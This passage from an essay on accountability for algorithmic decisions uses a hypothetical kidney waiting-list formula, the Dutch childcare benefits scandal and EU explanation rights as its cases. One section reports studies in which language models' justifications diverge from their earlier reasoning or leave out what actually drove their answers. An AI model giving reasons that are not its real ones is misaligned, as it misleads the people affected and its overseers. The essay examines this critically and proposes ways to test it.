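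The hospital's committee members could read a sample of patients' files and estimate where those patients should rank before seeing the list. Every few weeks, somebody could insert a known mistake, such as a wrong blood type or a missing year of dialysis, and record whether the committee catches it before the list takes effect. If the committee misses most of these mistakes, its signature is not evidence that anyone has checked the list. Even a committee that catches them all would only be applying the authority's rule correctly, so it would also need the power to report that the rule itself treats some patients badly.

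### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". We usually hold a manufacturer responsible for how a machine is built and an operator for how it is used. A machine that keeps learning may do something that neither could have predicted or prevented. It then seems unfair to blame either of them, and pointless to blame the machine.

Anyone with the weights can work out what the kidney formula will do, so it does not create this gap. It has an older problem, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. Respondents chose between imaginary patients, the company fitted the formula, managers bought it and the committee signed the list. Each can truthfully say that somebody else made the decisive choice.

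In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI, where nobody has clearly assigned the duties of buying, testing, monitoring and correcting a system. Agyei stresses that this doesn't mean there is no law. In one of the paper's cases, an American program used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much help they needed. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the program underestimated how ill the Black patients were. Everyone involved could have followed the rules for their own job.

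Many philosophers deny that learning machines leave a real gap in responsibility. People who choose to use an unpredictable system are responsible for that choice, just as someone who lets a dangerous dog roam isn't excused by not knowing whom it would bite. This argument is less convincing for a hospital that took every reasonable precaution than for a careless owner. But people can also accept responsibility in advance, without being at fault. Employers pay for their employees' negligence, and ministers sometimes resign over the errors of officials they have never met. The hospital's board could declare that it will answer for every ranking, whoever wrote the software.

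Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argue that AI can create four gaps in responsibility, which need different remedies. It can be unclear who deserves blame, who can explain the decision to those affected, who answers to the public, and who has a duty to prevent the next mistake. If a hospital board only compensates a patient harmed by an AI-assisted decision, the patient still doesn't know what happened, and nobody has to check later decisions for the same mistake.

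Filling the gap by holding the nearest person responsible can be unjust. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the crumple zone of a car, which takes the force of a crash to protect what is behind it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's poor safety culture. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was careless, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that hardly ever needs help, which people do badly. The transplant committee has much the same job. If its members are to answer for the list, they need time to examine it, the authority to stop it, and protection if stopping it annoys the managers who bought the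 system.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A short formula's weights fully explain its results, so it gives no separate explanation that could be inaccurate. A language model could give an inaccurate explanation if the hospital used one instead to read each patient's file, rank the patients and write them letters. Many such models write out reasoning before they answer and then write a justification for the user.

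Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, compared nine models' reasoning with their justifications on 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer. A judge model sorted each piece of reasoning and each justification by its main form of argument, such as an appeal to consequences, an established rule or an analogy. Each form has its own critical questions. For an appeal to consequences, one question is how likely those consequences are. The researchers put these questions to the models, and two judge models scored the replies.

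The comparison of reasoning with justification covers only eight of the nine models, because the maker of GPT-5.4 encrypts that model's reasoning. For these eight, the reasoning and the justification used different forms of argument on 20.5% to 42% of the dilemmas. Appeals to consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning to about 16% of the justifications. The most common form, which weighs actions by the values they serve, fell from about 72% to 67%. The models also defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their justifications.

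This is not a lying rate, because a decision can have more than one sincere reason. A doctor might decide to stop a treatment out of respect for a patient's wishes, then tell the family that continuing would bring only pain. She can sincerely hold both reasons and give the one the family will find easier to discuss. The judge model also had to pick one main form for each text, so a passage that mixes two forms could receive either label. For two of the eight models, the researchers had only the provider's summary of the reasoning.

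Agreement between the two texts would not prove sincerity either, because the written reasoning may leave out what produced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the first option was always correct. The models then tended to pick the first option on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern.

The result does weaken one argument for trusting a letter from the hospital. Seven of the nine models answered the critical questions well, failing at least one criterion in fewer than 13% of their scored defences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 did so in about half of theirs, mostly by hedging. So a system can defend its letter well even when the letter argues differently from the reasoning that came before the decision. Schuster and Kilov want AI to resemble "the wise judge, not the clever but unprincipled lawyer", but we can't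 tell which one a system resembles from how well it answers questions.

The hospital could run a different test. If a letter says that A is low on the list because a transplant would bring few extra years, staff can add five years to A's estimate and run the ranking again. If A's place doesn't change, the letter gave a false reason. This checks one reason at a time and may miss others, but it doesn't rely on the system's own explanation.

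### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands helps parents pay for childcare with an allowance that the tax authority pays in advance and can later reclaim. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), received no information about why an application had scored high.

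When the authority suspected fraud, it often stopped the payments. It could reclaim the whole year's allowance over any fault, even a missing signature or a small shortfall in the parents' own contribution. Parents on low incomes received the largest allowances and so owed the most, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority labelled many of them as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which excluded them from an ordinary repayment plan. People lost their homes and jobs. More than a thousand children from affected families went into care, though it is hard to establish how many would have anyway. The government has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims.

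The model was only one cause. Many families came under suspicion because investigators distrusted their childminding agency and suspected all its clients of fraud. Officials and courts also read the law to mean that a parent should lose a whole year's allowance over a small fault. But the model helped determine which parents officials examined, and those officials could not tell a parent why it had selected her.

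Parents could file an objection with the authority, which sometimes took years to reply, or go to court. Those who went to court found documents missing from their files, and the highest administrative court, the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the authority had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness. The same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, advised it to compensate parents, but they still waited years for redress.

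The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality data had been unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte returned to office after the election. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. A second parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024 that all three branches of the state had failed, and warned that it could happen again.

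On paper, the tax authority met both of Schuster and Kilov's conditions. A minister answered for it in parliament, and the law obliged it to give reasons that parents could challenge in court. Schuster and Kilov could fairly reply that neither condition held in practice, because the overseers lacked information and the parents were not given real reasons. But that makes their conditions harder to meet than they sound. Judging whether a forum works takes more than an organisation chart. It would help to know how long complaints take, how many succeed, and whether a successful complaint leads anyone to look for other people with the same problem.

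The Dutch parents also had to live with each decision while they disputed it. A kidney patient is worse off because she may die before a court rules. Her hospital would need a reviewer who can correct her place on the waiting list within days, and a rule about what to do if a kidney arrives in the meantime.

### Rights to explanation and review in the EU

A European patient's rights depend first on whether a human took part in the decision. The safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR cover only decisions based solely on automated processing, but a token human signature doesn't exempt a decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its staff were more than symbolically involved when drivers lost their accounts over alleged fraud. A committee that nearly always approves its list would have reason to worry about both this ruling and the EU Court of Justice's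 ruling on credit scores.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, much as the hospital could do by adding five years to A's estimate. The firm could not simply hand over a complicated formula. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

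The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies even when a human makes the decision. Its *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets people ask whoever used a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must rest on the system's output, have legal or similarly significant effects, and seem to the person to have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many used in credit scoring and in deciding who receives public services. A public hospital's kidney list would probably count. But Article 86 gives the patient only an explanation, and she would have to use another law to get the decision changed.

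It is also unclear whether she can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, did not change that date. But the regulation postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. A hospital could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before then, so it has no duty to explain. A patient could answer that Article 86 refers to the Act's published list of systems, which already includes systems like the kidney list.

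The delay also covers the duties to have competent people oversee such systems and to tell people when a system is used in decisions about them, so she might have a right to an explanation but not know that a system was used. The Act generally applies to systems in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

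The proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR are still undecided. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027.

### Whether a human being has to decide

Some people would object to the kidney list even if every explanation were true and every appeal quick, because they think certain decisions are so grave that a human being must make them and bear their moral weight. On this view, when a committee refuses a patient a kidney, at least one person should understand what she may lose, be able to hesitate, and have to live with the choice afterwards. The philosopher Bernard Williams observed that a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel a special kind of regret, and that we would think less of him if he felt nothing. People who object to the list think a patient who is ranked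 last is owed this kind of regret as part of her treatment, and a program does not feel it.

The lawyers Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) give a more political version of the argument, that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement in the same way. A juror could one day be a defendant, and a member of a committee that allocates kidneys could one day need one, but no software is in that position, however accurate it becomes.

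The usual reply is that human decisions are often worse than this picture suggests. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum cases, found that Colombians who applied in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Those judges presumably felt the weight of their decisions, but the outcome was still a matter of luck. People also misreport their own reasons, and nobody can rerun a judge's decision with one fact changed. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) argues on similar grounds that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would serve people better than a right to a human one.

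Schuster and Kilov accept that human decision-making can be opaque, but they don't want developers to use this as an excuse. Researchers can inspect and alter an AI system in ways they can't with a person, so we can reasonably expect truer explanations from it.

John Danaher (2022) uses the argument about moral weight to reach the opposite conclusion. Some choices are tragic, in that whoever makes them will wrong somebody or feel that they have. Danaher suggests that we might sometimes hand such choices to machines so that nobody has to bear the weight of making them. Transplant staff who have had to choose between two patients they know might be grateful. But the relief is a risk for the patient who loses, because people who no longer feel the weight of the choice may also stop asking whether the rule behind it is right.

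The argument about moral weight gives little support to the transplant committee as it now works, since members who approve 200 places in one meeting don't bear the weight of any of them. It would better support a committee that left the routine ordering to the software, answered publicly for the rule the software applies, and met any patient who thinks the rule has gone wrong in her case. The member who meets her would have to know her file, have the power to change her place, and tell her in person if the answer is no.
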